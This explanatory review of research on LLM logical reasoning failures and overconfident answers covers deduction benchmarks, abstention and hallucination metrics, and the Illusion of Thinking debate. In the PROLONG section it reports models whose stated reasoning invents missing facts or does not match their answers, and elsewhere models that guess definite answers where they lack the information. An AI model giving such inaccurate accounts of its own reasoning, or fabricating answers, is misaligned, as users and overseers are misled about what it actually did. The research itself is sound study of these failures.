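# Logical reasoning failures and confident answers on sparse data in large language models

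## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of writing to predict how a text continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers and ordinary users repeatedly complain that these models make errors in logical inference, and that they often give a definite answer when the information needed for it is missing or was rare in the training text.

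Suppose that anyone who wants to drive a car must have a driver's licence. It doesn't follow that someone who does not want to drive need not have one, since some other rule might require it. Logicians call this mistaken inference (if P then Q; not P; therefore not Q) denying the antecedent. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a problem of this form about the driving rule. Of the five models tested on it, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B judged the inference valid, while GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 rejected it.

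*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates when a model should abstain with a question that lacks a needed fact. A vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks how much to give her but doesn't mention her weight. A 10 kg dog would need 50 mg and a 30 kg dog 150 mg, so a model that answers with a number of milligrams has made up the weight.

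### Two claims, and where they meet

A model can reason incorrectly even when it has all the information it needs. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on deduction problems generated by a program. In one problem, the premises rule out any animal that builds nests, has webbed feet and lacks stripes, so the statement that such an animal exists is false. GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, failed to derive this and answered that the premises left the matter open.

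A model can also answer from too little information without making any faulty inference. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answered wrongly three times when asked for a person's birthday.

The claims overlap because recognising that premises do not settle a question is a logical task, and often a harder one than finding a proof. A single derivation shows that a statement follows from the premises, but showing that it is undetermined means showing that neither it nor its negation follows. One way to do this is to describe two situations that fit the premises, one where the statement is true and one where it is false.

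Zheng and colleagues report a good example of a reasoning failure, in which DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking added a fact of its own to the premises it was given. The premises include the false claim that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the question is whether it follows that no natural number is a Mersenne number. The premises leave this open. The model used the definition of Mersenne numbers as numbers of the form 2ⁿ − 1, inferred that these are odd, and answered "True". The conclusion does follow if the definition is added to the premises, but the task was to judge from the premises alone.

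On the 960 problems in that benchmark whose correct label was "Unknown", DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking gave a definite answer 17% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 25%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1% for GPT-5.4 at high effort. The best models of early 2026 therefore handled these problems well, but the test offered "Unknown" as one of three options, a hint that a dog owner's question doesn't include.

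### False, and cannot be determined

An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, whatever the subject matter. For example, if metals conduct electricity, iron is a metal and nails are iron, then nails must conduct electricity. The inference is still valid if "nails" is replaced throughout with an invented word. A valid inference can have false premises, and a model can reach the right conclusion from general knowledge without making the inference.

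Relative to a set of premises, a statement is true if the premises entail it and false if they entail its negation. If they entail neither, its truth cannot be determined from them. People confuse the last two cases, and so do models. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) gives the premise "some cats are black" and the conclusion "all cats are black", which a model marked as false because the premise did not prove it. The right label is "uncertain". (In conversation "some" usually suggests "not all", so the slip is a very human one.)

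Judging an answer also requires knowing the convention for unstated facts. A reader of a railway timetable is right to assume that a train that isn't listed doesn't exist. Zheng and colleagues point out that ProofWriter, an older set of deduction problems, comes with two labelling schemes, one that treats unstated facts as false and one that treats them as unknown. A reply that is correct under one scheme can be wrong under the other.

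An answer of "unknown" is also ambiguous evidence. It may reflect a real gap in the premises or just a failure to find the proof, so a high count of "unknown" answers can look like caution when many of them come from weak deduction. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 204 problems in logical notation, with a prompt that left no room for written reasoning. The model answered "unknown" on 41.5% of the problems whose premises settled the answer.

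### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This procedure produces both "Give her 50 mg" and "that depends on her weight", and it has no separate step that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

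*Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate base models (those with no training beyond text prediction), describes a model given the premises "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Sam made dinner". A base model continues with "Ann had lunch", which does not follow, and it does so with the same internal circuits that produce the valid conclusion in similar-looking cases. The paper argues against calling this a reasoning error, since nothing in the model's training aimed at valid conclusions. The argument seems right for base models but has much less force for assistants, which developers train further to follow instructions and answer correctly.

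A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. The usual method, reasoning training, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct ones. The written steps help a great deal with deduction. GPT-5.4 scored 60% on the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues with reasoning switched off and 97% at high effort. But if every training problem has an answer, replying "this cannot be determined" never earns a reward. Consistent with this, Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models from early 2025 were worse at abstaining than the models they were derived from.

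### Three kinds of sparse data

"Sparse data" means too little information to settle a question, and it covers three rather different situations.

*Thin training support* means that a fact or pattern appeared rarely or never in the training data. The birthday question is an example. Somebody knows the answer, but nothing in the wording shows that the training data may lack it. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) examined model answers about the authorship of 9,108 academic papers and found more invented authors for papers with fewer citations, with a correlation of about −0.48 in computer science. Citations are used here as a proxy for how often a paper appears in training text.

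*Missing premises* means that the prompt lacks information needed to determine the answer, as in the dog example. The user can fix this by adding a sentence. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish such questions from questions that have no agreed answer, which stay unanswerable whatever the user adds.

*Few observations* means that there is some evidence, but not enough to support a general conclusion. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), on models that diagnose faults in cloud services, illustrates the error of overgeneralizing with a model that sees one failed login request on one server and concludes that the whole service is down. This kind of inference should be judged by how much support the sample gives the conclusion, not by validity, because no sample strictly entails a claim about the cases outside it. If a single request, picked at random, fails, a 95% confidence interval for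 the true failure rate runs from 2.5% to 100%, so the observation excludes very little.

Different kinds of sparse data need different remedies. A web search may supply a rare fact, but it won't reveal the weight of somebody's dog, and only further requests will show how much of a service is down. The model also needs different abilities to notice each problem. If it reasons well enough, it can tell from the prompt that a premise is missing, but it can recognize thin training data on a fact only if its confidence tracks how well it learned that fact. A result about one kind of sparse data is therefore weak evidence about the others.

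### Fabrication, abstention, calibration

Fabrication is a specific false or unsupported statement presented as fact. The literature usually calls this hallucination, but definitions vary. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for confident, plausible falsehoods. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also includes output that is unsupported or unfaithful to the text supplied. If a model invents a birthday and happens to get it right, it has hallucinated only under the wider definition.

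Abstention means responding without a definite answer, by stating that the answer is unknown, pointing out what information is missing, or asking for it. The term does not include refusing a request on safety grounds. Abstention makes fabrication avoidable in principle. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* observes that accuracy can never reach 100% because some real questions are unanswerable, but that a model can still decline to answer them.

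A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A calibrated model can still often be wrong: one that gets half its answers wrong is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer 50% confidence.

### One hundred questions

Suppose two models take the same test of 100 answerable questions. Model A answers everything and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Model B gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 40.

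| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 50% | 45% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | wrong ÷ all questions | 50% | 15% |
| Wrong answers among answers given | wrong ÷ (correct + wrong) | 50% | 25% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstentions) | 100% | 27% |
| Correct minus wrong | correct − wrong | 0 | 30 |

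Model A has the highest accuracy but does worse on every other measure. Ranking models by accuracy alone therefore puts the guesser first, which is Kalai and colleagues' complaint about current evaluations. The three error rates can also mislead, because a model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 has an error rate of zero on all three but is useless. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives that model a score of 1, below B, but this assumes that one wrong answer cancels exactly one right answer, and in medicine one might want a heavier penalty for wrong answers.

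All three error rates are called the "hallucination rate". *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses wrong answers as a share of all questions, and separately reports them as a share of answers given. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, divides wrong answers by the number of questions not answered correctly, including partial answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses a different numerator, the number of cases where the model answered but should have abstained. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which studies models that invent names of software packages, has one rate per package mentioned and another per response. Refusals lower only the per-response rate.

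The choice changes how results look. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper behind the company's test of factual recall, gives GPT-5 an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The hallucination rate covers only the 61% of questions that the model did not get right, so GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions, not 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions. If the score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, Haiku scores higher, at roughly −6 against −10, even though it gave fewer than half as many correct answers.

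The problem persists in newer models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon the best net score (54).

The measures diverge when models abstain at different rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave acceptable descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of questions and Gemma on 59%, because Llama abstained far more. When abstention is not a factor, the choice of definition may make little difference. *Dreaming Up Authors* ranked its papers by three different rates of authorship error and got nearly the same order each time.

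### Fundamental, application-specific and robustness failures

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the research on where model reasoning breaks down. It defines a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. This definition is too broad to keep the two claims apart, because it covers a fabricated birthday as well as an invalid deduction, but the paper's classification of failures is useful.

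*Fundamental* failures are usually intrinsic to the architecture of language models and affect many tasks. An example from logic is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot infer "B is A". *Application-specific* failures belong to a particular domain, such as working out what another person believes. *Robustness* failures are masked by good scores and appear when someone changes a detail that should make no difference, like the order of the options or a character's name.

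The categories overlap. In their survey, Song and colleagues class cognitive biases as fundamental failures that show up as robustness problems. Calling a failure "fundamental" is also a claim about its cause, which a test of answers alone can't establish. The word shouldn't be read as "permanent" either. Song and colleagues list trouble with combining just two facts among the fundamental failures, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 stayed stable on the twenty-step problems of Zheng and colleagues. The comparison is loose, since those problems put every rule in the prompt and the models could write out their steps, but it suggests that some of these failures are specific to a generation of models.

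### What each kind of study can show

Computer-generated deduction problems come closest to isolating inference. The correct answer is certain, and the experimenter can raise the proof depth (the number of steps on the longest path from the given facts to the conclusion) while holding other things fixed. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) writes its problems in a programming language, so that ambiguous wording and background knowledge cannot interfere, and makes every rule necessary to the proof. Such problems are far from ordinary use, so a failure rate on them doesn't estimate how often an assistant misleads its users. Rewording experiments change only the logically irrelevant parts of a problem. If accuracy drops, the answers depended on something besides the logic, though the drop alone doesn't identify what.

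Unanswerable questions test whether a model detects missing information, but a test also needs answerable questions to show whether the model abstains too often. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* includes a test of 100 items on which abstaining is always correct, so a program that always abstained would get a perfect score. On a separate set, the instruction that eliminated hallucination in GPT-4o also made it abstain on 10% of the answerable items.

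Questions about rare facts can link errors to sparse training data, but mostly by using proxies for sparsity such as citation counts, and their answer keys contain mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates the error rate of its own question set at about 3%, which is enough to obscure small differences between models. Statistical theory can derive which errors to expect from training on text, given its assumptions, but how many of them remain after later training has to be measured. Measurements of confidence show whether a model's probabilities are accurate on average over many answers, but not whether any particular answer is right.

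Observing deployed assistants is the only study design that captures the answers users receive, with search tools and hidden instructions in place. But its results are the hardest to interpret, because someone has to check afterwards whether each answer is true, and an error may come from a bad inference, a missing fact or a poor search result.

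## Deduction tests with computer-generated problems

A model may answer a published exam question correctly because the question was in its training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, reports a possible case involving a mathematics contest for American school students. Models did worse on the 2025 exams than on the 2024 exams, although human contestants did better, possibly because the 2024 exams had had more time to leak into training data.

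Computer-generated problems have certain answers and adjustable difficulty. A program can also produce new problems for every test, so a model can't have memorised them, though it may well be familiar with the type of problem. Their weakness is the wording. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to turn logical formulas into English, which could easily have changed the logic, so they had the model translate the English back into formulas and ran a theorem prover on the result. They kept a problem only if the prover still gave the intended answer.

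In the early benchmarks RuleTaker (2020), ProofWriter (2021) and PrOntoQA (2023), a program wrote rules and facts in template English, and the model had to judge whether a statement followed from them. The proofs were at most about five steps deep, which was still difficult for models of the time.

### A small problem in Prolog

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* tests much deeper deduction. Its benchmark, PROLONG, uses Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. The fact `r(a)` means that object a has property r. Capital letters stand for any object, so the rule `p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X)` means that p holds of X and Y if q holds of Y and X, in that order, and s holds of X.

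Here is a small program with the same structure as an example in the paper. The question is whether `p(a,b)` follows from it.

```
t(X)   :- u(X).
r(b).
p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X).
v(a).
u(X)   :- v(X).
s(a).
q(X,Y) :- r(X), t(Y).
r(a).
```

Prolog solves this by backward chaining, which means starting from the question and looking for whatever would make it true.

1. The only rule for p requires `q(b,a)` and `s(a)`. The program lists `s(a)` as a fact, which leaves `q(b,a)`.
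2. The rule for q requires `r(b)` and `t(a)`. The first is a fact.
3. The rule for t requires `u(a)`.
4. The rule for u requires `v(a)`, which is a fact, so the proof is complete.

The longest path from the question to a fact passes through four rules, so the proof depth is 4. A single slip is enough to get the answer wrong. Someone who overlooks that the rule for `p` swaps its arguments will look for `q(a,b)`, which leads through `t(b)` and `u(b)` to `v(b)`. The program doesn't contain `v(b)`, so they will answer "unprovable".

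The generator builds such programs from the top down. It picks a statement to prove, writes a rule for it, then writes rules for the conditions in that rule, and so on until it reaches the chosen depth, where it lists the remaining conditions as facts. Each predicate (p, q and so on) has at most one rule, so the solver never has to choose between rules or backtrack. For an unprovable question, the generator copies the facts for a second set of objects and alters one of the copies, which breaks the proof at a single point. It then shuffles all the lines. Each program has one provable and one unprovable question, and there are 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22, for a total of 2,400 items.

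The proofs branch, so even a depth of 22 makes for a large program. A typical one has about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts and fills 62,000 tokens, and the proof requires every rule. An ordinary Prolog interpreter finds the proof in about half a second.

### The drift towards "unprovable"

The paper tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. All were close to perfect on shallow problems, and most declined sharply after depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 through depth 12, then fell steeply between depths 14 and 16. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight, stayed accurate until depth 16 but scored only 67% at depth 20. Half the questions are provable, so a program that always gave the same answer would score 50%. A model that solved about a third of the problems and guessed on the rest would score 67%.

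Beyond depth 10, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable" whether or not a proof existed, and GPT-5.5 did so to a lesser degree. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements and correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. It got at most 94 of 200 right, fewer than the 100 it would have gotten right by always answering "unprovable".

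*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* calls this a conservative bias, which seems generous, because "unprovable" is a definite claim about the whole program. A cautious answer would be that the search for a proof was incomplete, but the prompt allows only 1 for provable and 0 for unprovable. PROLONG thus shows that models give wrong definite answers when they lose track of a proof, but it can't show whether they would have abstained if given the option. The only non-answers came from models that ran out of tokens, as the Qwen3.5 models did on some problems as shallow as depth 10.

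The models' stated reasons are more troubling than their scores. When GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a provable statement, its reasoning summary typically began correctly but then listed a necessary fact as missing, although the fact was in the program. Sparse data can't explain this fabrication, because the prompt contained the fact.

GPT-5.5 often rejected a claim correctly without identifying why it was unprovable. At depth 22 it correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times, but it cited the missing fact in only 34 of these cases. In 21 cases it wrongly cited something that the program does support as missing, in 15 it gave a vague or incomplete argument, and in 14 it gave no reasoning at all. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the missing fact in 11% of its 91 correct rejections.

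GPT-5.5's figures call for some caution because OpenAI publishes only a summary of the model's reasoning, and the researchers used GPT-5.5 itself to sort the explanations, checking a tenth of them by hand. The 14 bare answers are no evidence either way, and without them the count is 34 out of 70. Still, a benchmark that scored only answers would give full credit for all 84, and the 21 demonstrably false explanations are enough to show that a right answer in this test often doesn't come from a right proof.

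### Depth, length and room to write

Deeper PROLONG problems are also longer (the correlation is 0.97), so the decline could come from the number of steps or the amount of text. To separate the two, the researchers generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked questions of different depths about each, so a question of depth 0 comes with as much text as a question of depth 10. The table compares the average accuracy of four open-weight models on this version with their results on the original problems.

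| Proof depth | Original problems: tokens | Original problems: accuracy | Shared programs (about 2,600 tokens): accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

A question of depth 0 requires no inference: the model only has to check whether a certain fact is on the list. Accuracy on this task fell from 99% to 86% when the list grew from two facts to a few hundred lines. In the last column, accuracy falls by 17 points as depth increases, even though the length stays the same. In the paper's regression, length and depth have effects of similar size. The experiment stops at depth 10 and leaves out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the relative effects may differ for the strongest models on the largest problems.

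The kind of text probably matters more than the number of tokens. When Zheng and colleagues added 20 distractors (rules that share terms with the real premises but don't affect the answer) to their problems, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 77% to 50%. When they added about the same amount of meaningless filler instead, it was 76%. The extra lines in a shared PROLONG program resemble distractors much more than filler, because they all look alike.

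Another possible cause is that the models wrote too little. By the benchmark's statistics, a full proof at depth 22 takes roughly 2,400 rule applications and 3,200 look-ups of facts, or about 5,600 steps. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average. That is under four tokens per step, hardly enough to write `p(a,b)`, so they can't have written out complete proofs. The paper acknowledges that raising the 64,000-token limit might improve accuracy, but these four models left most of the existing limit unused. Whether they would do better if made to write more is an open question.

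### Short problems and large ones

The decline in PROLONG is compatible with the stable results of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on Zheng and colleagues' twenty-step problems, because proof depth measures the longest path through a proof, not its size. A depth-20 problem in their benchmark has 20 basic rules, up to 20 distractors and at most about 1,400 tokens. A typical PROLONG problem of the same depth has 1,820 rules and 46,000 tokens. The best models of early 2026 could follow a chain of twenty steps but couldn't reliably keep thousands of steps in order.

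The weaker models in that benchmark show the same drift as in PROLONG, even though "Unknown" was one of the permitted answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "Unknown" to 30% of the statements that the premises contradicted, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off did so for 88%. Zheng and colleagues think that models tend to reason forwards from the premises towards the conclusion. This works well when the conclusion is true, but when it is false the model has to derive the opposite, and if it reaches neither it answers "Unknown". GPT-5.4's 92% score on the undetermined statements without reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise them, because it also answered "Unknown" to most of the false ones.

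*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) splits deduction into three skills and tests each on short arguments. The first is symbolization, which means translating a sentence into a formula, such as "every linguist admires Charlie" into ∀x(Lx → Rxc). The second is judging validity, where the model reads three to five premises and picks which of six candidate conclusions must follow. The third is building a countermodel, a small imaginary world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

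A world with two objects, 0 and 1, refutes the argument "all F are G; a is G; therefore a is F" if only 0 is F, both objects are G, and a names object 1. Showing that a statement is undetermined requires a world like this, where the premises are true and the statement is false, and another where the premises and the statement are all true. A program can check any proposed world and accepts every correct one.

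| Model (English problems for the first two tasks) | Validity | Symbolization | Countermodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99% | 94% | 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 85% | 89% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 76% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 79% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 72% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 14% | 0% |

The first two models are reasoning models, and Rabern and colleagues class the rest as conventional. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always identified the conclusion that followed but could rarely describe a situation in which a wrong one failed. Its high validity score is therefore weak evidence of how it reached its answers. Replacing the English words with nonsense words in the style of Lewis Carroll barely changed the averages, though changes of content do matter in other experiments.

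Rabern and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on two parts of deductive reasoning, but its validity score didn't improve. Training on 100,000 symbolization problems raised its symbolization score from 8% to 95%, and training on 100,000 countermodels raised its countermodel score from 0% to 23%. After training on both tasks together, its validity score fell from 37% to 21%, mostly because the model kept producing formal-looking steps and never chose an answer.

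The reasoning models' results are impressive, but the arguments are short and the countermodels need no more than three objects. Qwen3-32B scored 97% on validity here but only 63% on the larger problems of Zheng and colleagues. The two groups of models in the table also differ in much besides reasoning training, so comparing GPT-5.4's results with and without reasoning is cleaner.

### Problems that need search

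PROLONG problems never require the solver to make a choice. In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) tested models on logic grid puzzles, where the solver often has to assume something, follow it to a contradiction and start again. A puzzle has a row of houses whose occupants differ in name, drink, hobby and so on. Suppose there are three houses, the cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker, and the milk drinker isn't in house 2. The milk drinker can't be in house 1 either, because they have a neighbour on the left, so they must be in house 3.

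To generate a puzzle, a program fills in a grid at random, lists clues that are true of it, and removes clues while checking that only one solution remains. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible grids, which is 1,296 for three houses and four attributes and about 10¹⁷ for six of each. As a second measure of difficulty, Lin and colleagues counted how often Z3, a standard automatic solver, ran into a contradiction and had to backtrack.

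On 1,000 puzzles, OpenAI's o1 solved 81% and DeepSeek-R1 79%, while the best model without reasoning training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 36%. Model size helped little. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters solved 22.5% of the medium puzzles, 1.5% of the large ones and none of the largest. Letting a model try 128 times and counting a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right did not fix the problem either. Longer reasoning did help, and the o1 models wrote nearly ten times as many reasoning tokens as the others. Lin and colleagues call the decline on larger puzzles a "curse of complexity", but some decline is to be expected. The puzzles are NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as they grow, so a conventional program would slow down too.

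The models in that study are from early 2025 or before. On *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a set of puzzles whose solutions a computer can check, models released before late 2024 solved almost nothing, and the best models reached 27% when they had to answer in one go. GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at its highest reasoning setting as with no reasoning. But 35% of requests at that setting timed out or hit a technical error before the model returned any answer, so a good part of the remaining shortfall isn't evidence about its logic.

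### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about tests like these began in June 2025 with the Apple study, in which Shojaee and colleagues gave models four puzzles whose size could be adjusted. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked them.

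The reasoning models did better than ordinary models on puzzles of medium size. Past a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero for both kinds. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at about seven or eight disks. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had tokens to spare. Putting the solution method into the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalizes beyond a certain complexity.

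Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the experiment. The reply was clearly right that the study had counted impossible cases of the River Crossing puzzle as failures. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Six or more pairs cannot get across if the boat holds only three people. In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues limited the analysis to fewer than six pairs and replied that most of the models they tested had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

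Lawsen's second objection was that the models ran out of room or stopped to save space. One model had ended its list of moves early, with a remark about keeping the answer from getting too long. But the token counts don't support this explanation for failures at eight disks. A move takes about ten tokens, so the 255 moves need about 2,550, and the 64,000-token limit is reached only at 13 disks. Lawsen had first put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models rewrote the whole list at every step, but corrected this after readers objected. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Stopping early to save space would leave a list unfinished but wouldn't introduce wrong moves.

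The models may also have made small errors at a steady rate. Lawsen notes that if each token is right with probability p, a solution of T tokens is entirely right with probability pᵀ. At p = 0.999 this gives 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and 0.004% for ten, so accuracy can collapse without any change in how well the model reasons at each step. Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens. Accuracy still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. That rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, though a model can also make systematic errors. A constant error rate doesn't fit the data very well. At such a rate, if Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually erred by move 40, it should also have failed often at five disks, which take 31 moves, but it solved nearly all of those puzzles.

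Later tests settled part of the dispute. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so it never had to write a long answer. It still failed from around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) required Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several DeepSeek models to give the entire solution at once, and none of them cut it short.

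When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro easily handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large case is easy because two pairs can row across, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everyone is over, which takes 197 crossings. Nobody is ever separated from their agent, so there is nothing to work out after the first few trips. The boat for three allows no such routine. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had also argued.

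Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with the small puzzles for a two-person boat, the kind that the models in the Apple study had failed. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that those models had seen few River Crossing solutions in training, which would mean they failed partly because of sparse training data. Their Tower of Hanoi result has held up better as evidence that reasoning models of 2025 made mistakes when they carried out a long routine by hand. It doesn't show that such models can't reason in a general way.

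### Deduction without a computer

None of these tests let the model run a program. Lawsen asked four models to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen reports very high accuracy but ran too few trials to give exact figures. The solution is a standard textbook exercise, so the result mainly shows that the models knew the method. Models also failed when the prompt included the method, and together these results suggest that their weakness was in carrying out the steps. Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands.

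That is a fair reason for a study of reasoning, but it limits what we can infer from the scores about an assistant that can run code. Such an assistant could pass a PROLONG program to an interpreter and get the answer immediately. But people don't ask questions in Prolog, so someone has to translate the contract or company policy first. o3 translated 94% of single English sentences correctly. If it did equally well on each of 50 sentences, and the errors were independent, it would get all 50 right about 5% of the time. The assistant also has to recognize that the question calls for a program, which these tests don't measure.

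Leading models can solve hard mathematics problems yet fail at long deductions whose rules a patient beginner could apply. The two abilities do seem related, since Lin and colleagues found that the models that did well on their puzzles also did well on a standard mathematics benchmark. But a hard mathematics problem usually depends on finding the right idea, and the proof may then be fairly short. Because its steps mean something to the solver, an absurd intermediate result is often easy to spot. A large PROLONG problem requires thousands of look-ups but no ideas, and a wrong line looks just like a right one. Success in hard mathematics is therefore good evidence that a model can make difficult inferences, but much weaker evidence that it will get every step right in a long, tedious problem.

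The newest models in PROLONG date from April 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. The depth at which accuracy breaks down has increased quickly, from about five steps in the early benchmarks to sixteen for GPT-5.5, so the 67% isn't a reliable estimate for current models.

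## Experiments that change the wording but not the logic

Rewording experiments use pairs of problems that have the same logical form and correct answer and differ only in names, numbers, sentence order or the plausibility of the conclusion. A gap in accuracy too large to be due to chance must therefore come from the wording.

### A valid argument with an absurd conclusion

The classic material for such pairs is the syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. These two come from Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*:

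| | Believable version | Absurd version |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | All labradors are canines | All canines are cats |
| Second premise | All labradors are dogs | All canines are dogs |
| Conclusion | Some dogs are canines | Some dogs are cats |

To check the first argument, pick any labrador. It is a canine by the first premise and a dog by the second, so at least one dog is a canine. The second argument works the same way: any canine is both a cat and a dog, so at least one dog is a cat. The conclusion is false, but only because the first premise is. (Both arguments assume that the category named first isn't empty. Traditional logic allows this and modern logic doesn't, so a strict modern solver would reject both.)

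Someone who accepts the first argument and rejects the second has judged the conclusion rather than the inference. Psychologists call this a content effect, and it is strong in people. In a 1983 experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

### People and older models

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave the same three tasks to five models and, in a later version of the study, to almost 1,000 people in the UK. The models were Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, all long obsolete. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers, and the models didn't write out any reasoning.

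The easiest task was completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". People and models did well, and content had no statistically detectable effect on their accuracy. On syllogisms, people and all five models did worse when a valid conclusion was unbelievable or an invalid one was believable. Most of their errors came from accepting believable conclusions that didn't follow.

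The third task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that people drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

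In this experiment people did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15% beat chance, but only on realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people and also did better on realistic rules, though that difference was only marginally significant for two of the five models. But the models gave the wrong answer "D and 3" less often than people did, and more often picked the card that corresponds to F, which is irrelevant. The similar pattern of accuracy is therefore weak evidence that models and people reach their answers in the same way.

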